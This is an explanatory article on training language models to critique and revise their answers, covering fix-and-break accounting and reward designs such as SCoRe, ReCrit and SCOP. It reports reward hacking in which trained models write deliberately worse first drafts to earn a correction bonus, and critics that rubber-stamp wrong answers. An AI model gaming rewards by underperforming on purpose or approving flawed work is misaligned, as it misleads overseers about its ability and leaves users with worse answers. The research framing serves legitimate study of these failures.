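# Training language models to write critiques that change the final output

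## What it means for a critique to change an output

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in response to a request. Its first answer is often not the best it can produce, so developers add a step in which a model writes a critique of the draft and a model then uses the critique to revise it. This can help because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. But models write fluent criticism whether or not they have found a problem. Many critiques approve a draft that contains an error, and many others ask for changes that leave the error in place. Since 2022, researchers have trained models specifically to write better critiques, and judging whether the training worked requires a careful definition of success.

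### The loop

A *critique* is a text that assesses a draft, usually with a verdict (right or wrong), reasons and suggested changes. The model that writes it is the *critic*. The *actor* is the model that writes the draft and revises it after reading the critique. The critic can then assess the revised draft, and the actor can revise it again.

One model can both write an output and critique it. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used separate prompts to have a single model write a draft, comment on it, and rewrite it using the comments. They repeated the last two steps for up to four rounds and did no training. Their prompts asked for comments that pointed to a particular phrase and proposed a concrete action. In one example, the draft was a program that added the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The model commented that the loop was slow and proposed the formula N(N+1)/2,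 which it then used in the revision. Scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks. The content of the comments affected scores on at least some tasks. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none.

The other form uses a separate critic. In an experiment from *ToolRM* (2025), a small model drafted calls to software tools, a second model of the same size criticised them, and the first model edited its draft. Accuracy was 11.4 points higher with a critic trained for the task than with no critic, but only 2.0 points higher than with the untrained version of that critic, so most of the gain came from having a critic rather than from training it.

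It is easier to tell whether critiques improved the final answer when the critic is a separate model. If one model writes both the drafts and the critiques, training that changes its critiques also changes its drafts, so a better final answer may come from a better first draft. With a separate critic, researchers can freeze the actor, the model that writes and revises the answer, and attribute the difference to the critiques.

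### Rubber-stamping and its neighbours

*Rubber-stamping* means approving drafts whether or not they are correct. A critic should approve correct drafts, so only its responses to incorrect drafts can show whether it is rubber-stamping.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a language model judged 100 machine-written plans, and a conventional checking program established which were valid. The model accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Its verdicts were correct 61% of the time, compared with 55% if it had accepted every plan. These figures somewhat exaggerate the model's leniency, because the loop ran for up to 15 rounds and stopped at the first approval, so the sample overrepresents plans the model approved. *Self-Refine* reports a similar result without that sampling problem. On school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's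 comment was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although only 74.8% of its answers were right. If both figures describe the same drafts, it approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. The loop raised its score on those problems by 0.2 points.

Other failures produce equally disappointing results but need different fixes. Sometimes the critic objects correctly and the actor ignores the objection. The problem is then *adherence*, the degree to which the revision carries out what the critique asked for. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) treats verification, writing a critique and acting on a critique as separate tasks, and models did poorly at all three in its tests on hard reasoning and planning puzzles.

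An actor can also accept the verdict and still not find the right answer. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told five models whether each of their multiple-choice answers was wrong, without revealing the right option. Accuracy was between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o) higher than with unaided self-reflection. Those gains are modest for a perfect verdict, and some of the corrections are due to chance, because a model that drops a wrong first choice from four options and guesses among the rest will be right a third of the time.

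Cosmetic edits, which reword a sentence or reorder some steps but leave the wrong answer in place, are harder to spot. Training can make this worse. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes *behaviour collapse*, in which a model learns to give a good first attempt followed by little or no revision. They designed their method, SCoRe, to prevent it.

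A revision can also make a correct answer wrong, either because the critic objected to something sound or because the actor changed more than the critic asked for. Of the failures described here, only this one leaves the user worse off than no critique would have.

A critic may approve a bad draft because it can't tell that the draft is bad, or because it can tell but fails to put the flaw into words. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found a way to measure the second possibility in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained one model to answer questions, estimate whether an answer contained any flaw, and write critiques. Then they sampled two answers per question and kept one, choosing either by the model's own flaw estimate or by the severity of the flaw its critique identified. Humans, or a program on artificial tasks, judged whether the critique was valid.

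On summarisation, the flaw estimates picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Flaw estimates also did better on 3-SAT, a logic task, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. So on some tasks these models had usable information about quality that did not appear in their critiques. Saunders and colleagues note that part of the summarisation gap may instead arise because a flaw estimate can exploit hints, such as a careless author's writing style, that a critique could not state as flaws.

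### Counting fixes and breaks

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong. Each problem then goes through the loop in one of four ways: right before and right after, right then wrong, wrong then right, or wrong both times. Only two of these change the score. Call the share of all problems that go from wrong to right the *fixes*, and the share that go from right to wrong the *breaks*. Then

final accuracy = draft accuracy + fixes − breaks.

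The *net gain* is fixes minus breaks. For any model on any set of problems, final accuracy equals first-attempt accuracy plus the net gain. Kumar and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Flash, without training in self-correction, solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems at the first attempt. When asked to correct itself, it fixed its answers to 4.6% of the problems and broke its answers to 15.8%, which lowered its accuracy to 41.4%.

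Suppose that 80 of the drafts for 100 problems are right and 20 are wrong, and that the actor revises only the drafts the critic objects to.

| Critic | Objects to wrong drafts (of 20) | Objects to right drafts (of 80) | Verdict accuracy | Fixes | Breaks | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 9 | 2 | 87% | 6 | 1 | 85% |
| Aggressive | 18 | 25 | 73% | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 80% |

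The first two critics have the same net gain of five points, but the aggressive critic gives ten people a wrong answer when they would have received a right one, while the cautious critic does this to only one. However, training could improve the aggressive critic more. Without its breaks, final accuracy would reach 95%, compared with 86% for the cautious critic without its single break.

The bottom row shows why verdict accuracy is a poor measure of usefulness. A critic that approves everything is right about all 80 correct drafts, so it scores 80% while changing nothing. The aggressive critic scores lower, although it improves the final answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using data on 37 models. Models that were better at solving problems tended to have higher verdict accuracy, but they also tended to accept a larger share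 of wrong answers from themselves or from models of the same family.

Accuracy can stay nearly the same after revision because the model changes no answers or because its fixes and breaks nearly cancel out. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), OLMo-3-7B decided whether to keep or change its answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Every recorded decision was to keep the answer, including 432 that were recorded by default because there was no explicit decision, so all 533 right answers stayed right and all 786 wrong answers stayed wrong. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%, but the model had fixed its answers to 12.75% of the questions and broken its answers to 13.25%.

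Papers that report only the scores before and after revision don't show how many wrong answers the model fixed and how many right answers it broke. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) worked back from a published GPT-4 result in which self-correction lowered the number of right answers from 191 to 183 out of 200. Those totals could mean that GPT-4 fixed none of its 9 errors and broke 8 right answers, that it fixed all 9 and broke 17, or anything in between.

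Papers also use different denominators. Kumar and colleagues and Stav and colleagues report fixes as a share of *all problems*. Zhang and Reitich mainly use the share of *wrong drafts* that become right (Zhang's "recovery rate", Reitich's "correction rate") and the share of *right drafts* that become wrong. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) also measures the share of wrong drafts fixed, which it calls the "Critique Score", and defines its "Confidence Level" as the share of right drafts that stay right.

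The two conventions can make very different break rates look similar. Zhang reports that Llama-3.1-8B, revising its answers to the school mathematics problems, overturned 19.1% of its right drafts. That is 3.3% of all problems. Gemini 1.5 Flash overturned right drafts on 15.8% of all problems, which is 30% of its right drafts.

Each convention has its use. Shares of all problems add up to the change in score. Shares of right and wrong drafts describe the reviser more directly, and they show how its value depends on the drafts it receives:

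net gain = (share of drafts wrong × share of those fixed) − (share of drafts right × share of those broken).

The aggressive critic in the table fixes 75% of wrong drafts and breaks 12.5% of right ones. If those rates hold when 95% of drafts are right, it fixes fewer than 4 drafts in every 100 and breaks nearly 12, so accuracy falls by about 8 points. The cautious critic, which fixes 30% of wrong drafts and breaks 1.25% of right ones, still gains a fraction of a point. Reitich calculates that to break even at 75% draft accuracy, a critic must fix wrong drafts at 3 times the rate it breaks right ones, and at 95% it must fix them at 19 times that rate. A critic that improves an actor's accuracy can therefore start to reduce it as the actor gets better, even if the critic doesn't change.

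### What untrained models could do

The training methods were a response to disappointing results from prompting. *Self-Refine* and similar work had suggested that prompting alone could make a model improve its own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on reasoning problems with no outside feedback and found that accuracy mostly fell. After two rounds, GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics problems, and Llama-2 from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% on common-sense questions after one round. The paper also found that several earlier successes had used the true answers to decide when to stop revising, so a correct answer could never be changed to a wrong one.

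Some other reported gains from self-correction were partly due to a weak first prompt. *Self-Refine* had reported large gains on writing a sentence that contains a long list of given concepts. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the draft scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* that models had particular trouble judging their own outputs, although prompting them to check their mathematics answers before presenting them still cut errors by 9.55% on average.

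Results from 2026 are more mixed. Stav and colleagues tested five newer models and found reliable gains where an answer is easy to verify. On logic formulas, where a model can check a proposed solution clause by clause, Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and none of the five models turned correct answers into wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems. In Zhang's survey of 29 open models, always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The survey's largest gain on school mathematics was Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0%. That model's first-attempt accuracy was far below GPT-3.5's in 2023, so the objection about weak first prompts may apply there too.

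In a separate comparison on yes/no reading questions, Zhang tested five wordings of the revision instruction on 11 models. All five lowered accuracy on average. The more forcefully an instruction pushed for a change of answer, the more the correct answers made wrong outnumbered the wrong answers corrected.

### How training changes a model

The simplest kind of training is *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect examples of good responses and adjust the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce them, token by token. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that reinforcement learning instead works on whole responses and also shows the model which responses to avoid. A model fine-tuned on critiques learns to imitate ones that somebody else wrote or selected, and it can pick up the tone of a good critique without the judgement behind it.

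In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes a response, something gives it a score, called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests, giving 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Practitioners call this a verifiable or checkable reward.

The usual way to turn rewards into changes is a *policy gradient*. The "policy" is the model itself, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. For a response y to a prompt x with reward r, the method moves the parameters in the direction

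(r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that response, ∇ marks the direction that would raise it fastest, and b is a baseline, roughly the reward to expect on that prompt. A response that beats the baseline becomes more likely and one that falls short becomes less likely. (Some methods estimate the baseline with a second network that reinforcement learning researchers also call a "critic". It writes no critiques.)

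A model trained this way can start producing strange text that scores well. Many methods therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model before this stage of training. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects omit the penalty.

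*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), needs no second network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem and only the first is right, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the right answer an *advantage* of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. These advantages replace (r − b) above. If two of the four answers were right, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the model learns nothing from that problem except through any KL penalty.

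None of these methods evaluates the parts of a response separately. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the revised answer is right. The reward is 1 when a good critique helps correct a wrong draft, but it is also 1 when the critic approves a draft that was already right, or when the actor ignores a nonsensical critique of a right draft. A model can therefore increase its reward by getting more drafts right, without improving its critiques.

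## Training one model to correct its own first attempt

In September 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that this happens in practice and proposed a way to avoid it. Their method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), trains a single model to answer a problem, read its answer, and answer again. Later researchers have extended SCoRe, compared their own methods with it, and found settings where it fails.

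The model gets no outside help between the two attempts. Before the second, it is always told, in the same words, that there might be an error in the solution and that it should correct any error and rewrite the solution. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when a product equivalent to 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. In its first attempt, it calculated 192 and gave the remainder as 1. In its second, it replaced 8 with 1 (the remainder when 8 is divided by 7), got 24, and gave the correct remainder, 3.

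The instruction also tells the model to output only the solution, so a SCoRe model never writes a critique. Any judgement it makes about the draft is visible only in what it changes.

### Why imitating corrections fails

An obvious way to teach a model to correct itself is to fine-tune it on examples of correction. Kumar and colleagues tried two versions of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a collection of competition problems. For the first, based on an earlier method called STaR, they sampled many two-attempt sequences, kept those in which a wrong draft led to a right revision, and fine-tuned the model on them, running the process three times. For the second, Pair-SFT, they paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, so the second answer was not written as a revision of the first. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right.

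| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixes | Breaks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | −11.2 |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% | −14.2 |
| STaR plus right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | +0.4 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% | +1.8 |
| Pair-SFT plus right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Every STaR example starts from a wrong draft, so the training data include no cases where the model should keep its answer, and the trained model changed more right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples in which both the draft and the revision are right removed that increase but halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. Adding them to Pair-SFT produced a model whose revisions never changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. No version corrected more than 5.4% of the problems,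 compared with 4.6% without training. The versions that helped did so almost entirely by making the model spoil fewer right answers.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how much of the text changed between attempts. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, while the fine-tuned models mostly made small edits or none. Small edits can still change the final answer, which is how the STaR model could turn many correct answers into wrong ones while changing little of the text.

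Part of the trouble is *distribution shift*, meaning that the mistakes in the training examples differ from those the model makes later. To test for this, the researchers had the Pair-SFT model correct two sets of drafts as training went on. The original model had written one set, which stayed fixed, and the model in training wrote new drafts for the other. Its correction rate rose on the fixed drafts but fell on its own drafts.

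The same split appeared in programming. On a repair test built from another model's faulty programs, Pair-SFT raised the success rate from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the Pair-SFT model revised its own programs on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, a weakness the repair test did not reveal.

In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to write critiques over three rounds. The third-round model scored 32.5 when it critiqued second-round solutions and 24.8 when it critiqued its own. But the models from the first two rounds scored even lower on those third-round solutions (19.6 and 19.3), so some of the gap may be because the mistakes that remain in the third round are harder for any critic to judge.

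Training on fresh drafts is not enough by itself to make imitation work. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter code model to repair programs it had just written, given the error message. The target was another correct program for the same problem, which, as in Pair-SFT, need not resemble a repair of the draft. The model repaired 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 after six rounds. Those counts are too small to show a decline, but they show no improvement either, and accuracy on HumanEval fell from 79.6% to 77.4% while results on the training problems improved. The repair examples may not be the only cause, because training also included reinforcement learning and a task of choosing the better of two programs.

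### Why plain reinforcement learning also collapses

Reinforcement learning removes distribution shift because the model always practises on the drafts it currently writes. Kumar and colleagues first tried the simplest form, in which the model attempts each problem twice and receives a reward of 1 if the second answer is right. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not widen, and the model soon stopped changing its answers, a failure known as behaviour collapse. *PAG* (2025) reports the same sharp fall in the share of changed answers under plain two-attempt training, and finds that SCoRe only partly prevents it.

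Kumar and colleagues explain the collapse by noting that two strategies can earn full marks on the training problems. The model can learn to find and correct its mistakes, or it can learn to answer well on the first attempt and then change nothing. A large model that sees the training problems repeatedly can become so good at them that it has few mistakes left to correct. On new problems it makes mistakes again, and it has had no practice in correcting them.

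The model's starting point explains why training ends up at the less useful of two tied strategies. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *MM-ReCoder* that when a model's revisions do more harm than good on average, the reward favours repeating the draft. Gemini 1.5 Flash's revisions lost 11.2 points, which it could have recovered by copying every draft unchanged, without any ability to correct. As a model copies more, it makes fewer real revisions, so training has fewer successful ones to reinforce.

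### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe makes "answer well, then change nothing" less profitable. Stage I rewards the second attempt while holding the first near the original model. Training maximises the average of

r₂ − β₂ × KL(first attempt ‖ base model),

where r₂ is 1 if the revision is right and 0 otherwise, and this KL penalty applies only to the draft. Kumar and colleagues set β₂ to 0.1 on MATH, ten times the weight of the ordinary KL penalty that covers both attempts. The drafts therefore stay about as good as they were. Copying them can recover the points that bad revisions were losing, but to earn any more than that the model has to fix something.

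Stage II trains both attempts. With r₁ as the reward for the draft, the second attempt now earns

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁).

The added term, the *progress bonus*, is +α if the revision corrects a wrong draft, −α if it makes a correct draft wrong, and zero if correctness doesn't change. In the experiments, α was 10.

To see what each part contributed, Kumar and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time on MATH:

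| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

Removing Stage I halves the net gain, and removing the bonus cuts it by about 40%. On the 500-problem test set, these differences amount to 11 and 9 problems. Single-attempt training produced the best drafts, but revising them lowered the model's score by 2.4 points.

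### When a staged mistake pays

The progress bonus creates an incentive of its own. Adding the rewards for both attempts gives

total = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

which works out as follows:

| Draft → revision | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −1 | −9 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model receives a total reward of 1 + α for correcting a wrong draft and 2 for getting both attempts right. Whenever α is above 1, a model that can already solve the problem would therefore receive more by writing a wrong draft and then correcting it. The trained SCoRe model fixed 14.5% of its wrong drafts on MATH and broke 2.3% of its right ones. At those rates and α = 10, even ordinary mistakes would be rewarded almost as much as right drafts, with an average total of about 1.6 for a wrong draft and 1.7 for a right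 one.

SCoRe avoids this by training each attempt only on its own reward, so the draft is reinforced according to r₁ and gets no share of the bonus. Kumar and colleagues did this by setting the *discount factor* γ, which controls how much later rewards count towards earlier actions, to zero. If γ were above zero, the draft would also receive γ times the second attempt's reward, and a staged mistake followed by a fix would earn more than two right answers whenever γα is greater than 1. With α at 10, that happens at any γ above 0.1. The researchers also tried γ = 0.8 with α reduced to 1. At those values a staged mistake earns less than two right answers, but the model collapsed into not revising.

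Assigning credit this way also means that, on average, the bonus pushes the second attempt in the same direction as a plain reward of 1 + α for a right answer, whatever the draft was. The model can't change r₁ when it writes its revision, so the r₁ term lowers the reward of every possible revision equally and doesn't affect how they rank. The bonus gives the second attempt more weight relative to the first attempt and the KL penalty, but it doesn't specifically favour changing an answer over keeping a right one.

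SCoRe's results show little sign that the model learned to make mistakes on its first attempt so that it could correct them on its second. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on MATH. On HumanEval it fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems out of 164.

Groups that assigned credit differently have seen the exploit happen. Tang and colleagues trained a model to write programs that redraw charts, and scored each two-attempt sequence as a whole. The reward was the quality of the second chart, plus 0.1 if it beat the first. With the bonus, 64.5% of first programs ran, compared with 91.8% without it, and 87.5% of charts improved on revision, compared with 3.4%. Yet the final charts scored almost the same, 84.3 with the bonus and 83.9 without. A bonus of 0.1 was enough to cause the exploit because a good first chart earned nothing directly.

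Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, saw the same behaviour when they rewarded only the difference r₂ − r₁. Training often raised the difference by lowering r₁. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, also report seeing the exploit in their own code. A large net gain is therefore weak evidence of better correction unless first-attempt accuracy has held up.

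### Where SCoRe's gains came from

On MATH, SCoRe turned a net loss of 11.2 points into a net gain of 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of this, 14.4 points came from breaking fewer right answers and 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. Breaks fell from 79 problems to 7, and fixes rose from 23 to 29. The best imitation methods had already achieved much of the reduction in breaks.

The count of fixes slightly understates SCoRe's improvement, because better first drafts leave fewer mistakes to fix. The share of wrong drafts that the model corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%, and the mistakes still present in first drafts after training were probably harder to fix. Even so, the trained model failed to correct about 85% of its wrong drafts.

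HumanEval gives better evidence that training can teach repair. For that test, Kumar and colleagues trained an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on a different set of programming problems, MBPP. The net gain rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points. Fixes nearly doubled, from 13 problems to 25, while breaks fell from 8 to 5. The untrained model rarely broke correct programs, so there was less to gain from preventing breaks, and most of the improvement came from additional fixes.

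SCoRe compares less favorably with training on single attempts if a developer only wants right answers. Training on single attempts reached 61.8% on MATH with one answer per problem, while SCoRe reached 64.4% with two. SCoRe therefore solved 13 more problems out of 500 but generated roughly twice as much text when used.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether generating more independent attempts would work better than correcting existing ones. With 32 solutions per problem and a majority vote, independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while 16 attempts followed by 16 corrections raised it by 10.5. Corrections therefore helped more than additional independent attempts, at least with 32 solutions. Further rounds of correction helped only slightly before accuracy levelled off, which is unsurprising because the model had been trained to make just one.

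### Setting a reward for each outcome

SCoRe's bonus uses a single number, α, for both fixes and breaks. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, instead chose a separate reward for each of the four outcomes. Their model answers a science question and then receives a stock message that disputes its answer, asks for a check, or agrees. None of the messages contains evidence, so their tone is no guide to whether the answer is right. The model then answers again and earns

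- 1.0 for a fix,
- 0.6 for keeping a right answer,
- −1.0 for a break,
- −0.1 for staying wrong.

Training on the second answer depends on how much more reward success earns than failure from the same draft. This difference is 1.6 when the draft is right and 1.1 when it is wrong, so these weights favor protecting right answers somewhat over repairing wrong ones. SCoRe's bonus makes the two differences equal. Under these weights, a fix still earns more than two right answers, but Xu and colleagues place most of the training on the second answer, so a deliberately bad draft gets little reward.

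They added the parts of the method one by one to a 9-billion-parameter model and averaged the results over three sets of questions in chemistry, biology and earth science:

| Version | Fixes | Breaks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.78% | 2.68% | +0.11 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89% | 3.72% | +0.17 |
| Reward based on the four outcomes | 7.54% | 3.33% | +4.21 |
| With adjusted weights | 7.27% | 2.17% | +5.10 |
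| With more weight on the second answer | 8.11% | 1.68% | +6.43 |
| With a finalisation module | 13.54% | 4.58% | +8.97 |

Rewarding only the final answer increased both fixes and breaks, which cancelled out. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the later improvement to rewards that vary more within each group of samples. Suppose four sequences all end with a right answer, but only one began with a wrong draft. A final-answer reward gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which provides no training signal for GRPO. ReCrit gives 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, which produces advantages of about +1.73 for the fix and −0.58 for each of the others. The update reinforces the fix but also mildly discourages three correct decisions to keep an answer.

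The table's last row includes the finalisation module, a separately trained model of the same size that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. Xu and colleagues present it as settling on a consistent final answer, but it increased breaks as well as fixes, so it seems more like a third attempt at the question. Their headline result for this model, a rise from 45.4% to 55.6% after criticism, includes the module, while the untrained model's figure doesn't. Without the module, the trained model reached 53.0%, which is still a large gain.

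The weights also need careful tuning. Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 increased fixes from 3.48% to 5.09%. At 0.4, fixes dropped sharply and breaks rose, presumably because the model had started changing answers without good reason.

*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) also bases the reward on whether the model revised at all. Revising a right answer into another right answer incurs a penalty, a failed repair incurs a mild one, and leaving the draft alone scores zero on this part of the reward. This discourages cosmetic edits, but a model that seldom repairs its mistakes could score higher by approving wrong drafts than by trying to fix them, which would bring back rubber-stamping.

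### Rewarding a written critique as well

None of these methods pays for a critique as such. Bao and colleagues do, in a method called SCOP that trains one model to write a draft, a critique and a correction. A right draft earns 1, and a right correction earns 1 plus a bonus. To score the critique, they sample n corrections from it and count the number m that are right. The critique earns

m/n + h,

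where h is −1 if hand-written rules detect an invented claim in the critique and 0 otherwise. Deliberate mistakes don't pay under this scheme, because the bonus for a right correction is the same whatever the draft was, and a right draft always adds 1.

The critique's reward still depends on the final answer, so an empty critique of a correct draft can score close to 1. Researchers who train a separate critic have the same problem.

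Bao and colleagues compared SCOP with their own version of SCoRe on two 7-billion-parameter models:

| Model and method | First attempt | After correction | Fixes | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, SCoRe | 52.3% | 53.6% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math, SCOP | 53.2% | 57.4% | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5, SCoRe | 72.1% | 74.8% | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5, SCOP | 71.3% | 76.6% | 11.7% | 6.4% |

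SCOP's advantage came mostly from fewer breaks on DeepSeek-Math and from more fixes on Qwen2.5, where breaks rose slightly. Its Qwen2.5 drafts were also the weakest of the five methods tested, 2.6 points below Pair-SFT's, so some of its larger net gain reflects a lower starting point. The paper's main results give SCOP higher final scores, 60.4% and 78.6%, on what appears to be the same test set, although the other methods' figures match.

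Removing the critique reward lowered average accuracy across four mathematics tests by 4.6 points for DeepSeek-Math and 5.2 for Qwen2.5. This is fairly good evidence that the reward helps, though we can't tell whether the critiques became more accurate or merely more useful as extra practice. When Bao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a fixed set of drafts, accuracy rose and then fell, so stale drafts are a problem for reinforcement learning as well as for imitation.

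### Comparing revisions of the same draft

Tang and colleagues dealt with credit assignment by changing which samples the training compares. In their chart task, the model sees the picture its first program drew, or an error message if the program crashed, before it revises. This feedback makes crashes easy to fix and can make a model look better at revising than it is. Without this training, Qwen3-VL-8B's average score rose by 1.5 points on revision because more of its programs ran. On charts whose programs ran both times, its score fell by about 1 point.

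The first stage of their reinforcement learning samples one draft and then eight revisions of that same draft. GRPO compares the eight with each other and trains only the revisions. Since they all share a draft, neither a good draft nor a deliberately bad one can affect the comparison. The second stage returns to full sequences, each with its own draft. The researchers compared several versions, with charts scored out of 100:

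| Training | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Charts made worse | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequences, final score only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| Full sequences, bonus and half credit for the draft | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Shared draft | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared draft, then full sequences, final score only | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
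| Shared draft, then full sequences, bonus and half credit for the draft | 83.7 | 83.5 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 81.1% |

Rewarding only the final score gave the best result, but only when it followed the shared-draft stage. When used from the start, it led the model to repeat its code nearly half the time. The order matters for much the same reason as in SCoRe. The model needs some ability to revise before a reward for the final score can reinforce revising.

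Half credit for the draft was meant to stop the model from writing bad first programs on purpose. It did, but it also brought back collapse, and the model repeated its code on 81.1% of charts (last row). Rewarding good drafts removes the incentive to make deliberate mistakes, but it makes copying more attractive. Tang and colleagues got better results by leaving the extra terms out of the reward.

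The final system added a reward from a model that judged the charts' appearance. It scored 84.8 after one revision and 86.5 after three. An otherwise similar model trained on single attempts scored 84.3 without revision. As with SCoRe on MATH, much of the benefit of training was present without any revision. Among charts that ran both before and after one revision, 7.3% improved and 4.5% got worse.

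### Smaller models

Stage I of SCoRe relies on the assumption that a model's two attempts can diverge. Cho and colleagues found that this assumption fails for code models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. When they ran Stage I on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the KL penalty on the first attempt grew uncontrollably and the reward fell to zero.

Cho and colleagues traced the failure to how little the model revised. In 93% of the cases where its second program was wrong, that program differed from the first by an edit-distance ratio of 0.05 or less. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the figure was 32%. Because the two programs were so similar, a penalty that kept the first from changing also kept the second from changing, while the reward pushed the second to change. To check this explanation, they first fine-tuned the small model to write two different programs, and Stage I then ran without collapsing.

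Their own method, CoCoS, drops the special penalty on the draft and rewards the whole sequence with

γr₁ + (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are now the fractions of tests passed and γ is a weight on the draft. At γ = 0 only the difference counts, and the model lowered its first score. At γ = 1 the formula reduces to r₂, and the model failed to learn to correct itself. Cho and colleagues chose 0.5.

At that setting, a complete fix earns 1 and two right programs earn only 0.5, and the reward trains both attempts, so the model could still gain by making mistakes on purpose and then fixing them. This didn't become the norm, probably because the model fixed only about a fifth of its wrong programs. An average wrong draft therefore earned around 0.2, less than half of what a right one earned. A stronger model might be able to exploit the same reward.

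On MBPP, CoCoS took Qwen2.5-1.5B from 45.0% on the first attempt to 54.2% on the second. Revision fixed wrong answers on 11.0% of the problems and broke correct ones on 1.8%. A version that trained only the second attempt went from 46.4% to 48.6%. Partial credit for passing some tests helped, since the second attempt reached only 51.2% with all-or-nothing rewards. The ability to revise carried over less well to new problems, and the same model gained 3.0 points from revision on HumanEval. For Llama-3.2-1B, most of the benefit was in the first attempt, and revision raised its MBPP score only from 57.2% to 59.4%.

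### Revising in response to an argument

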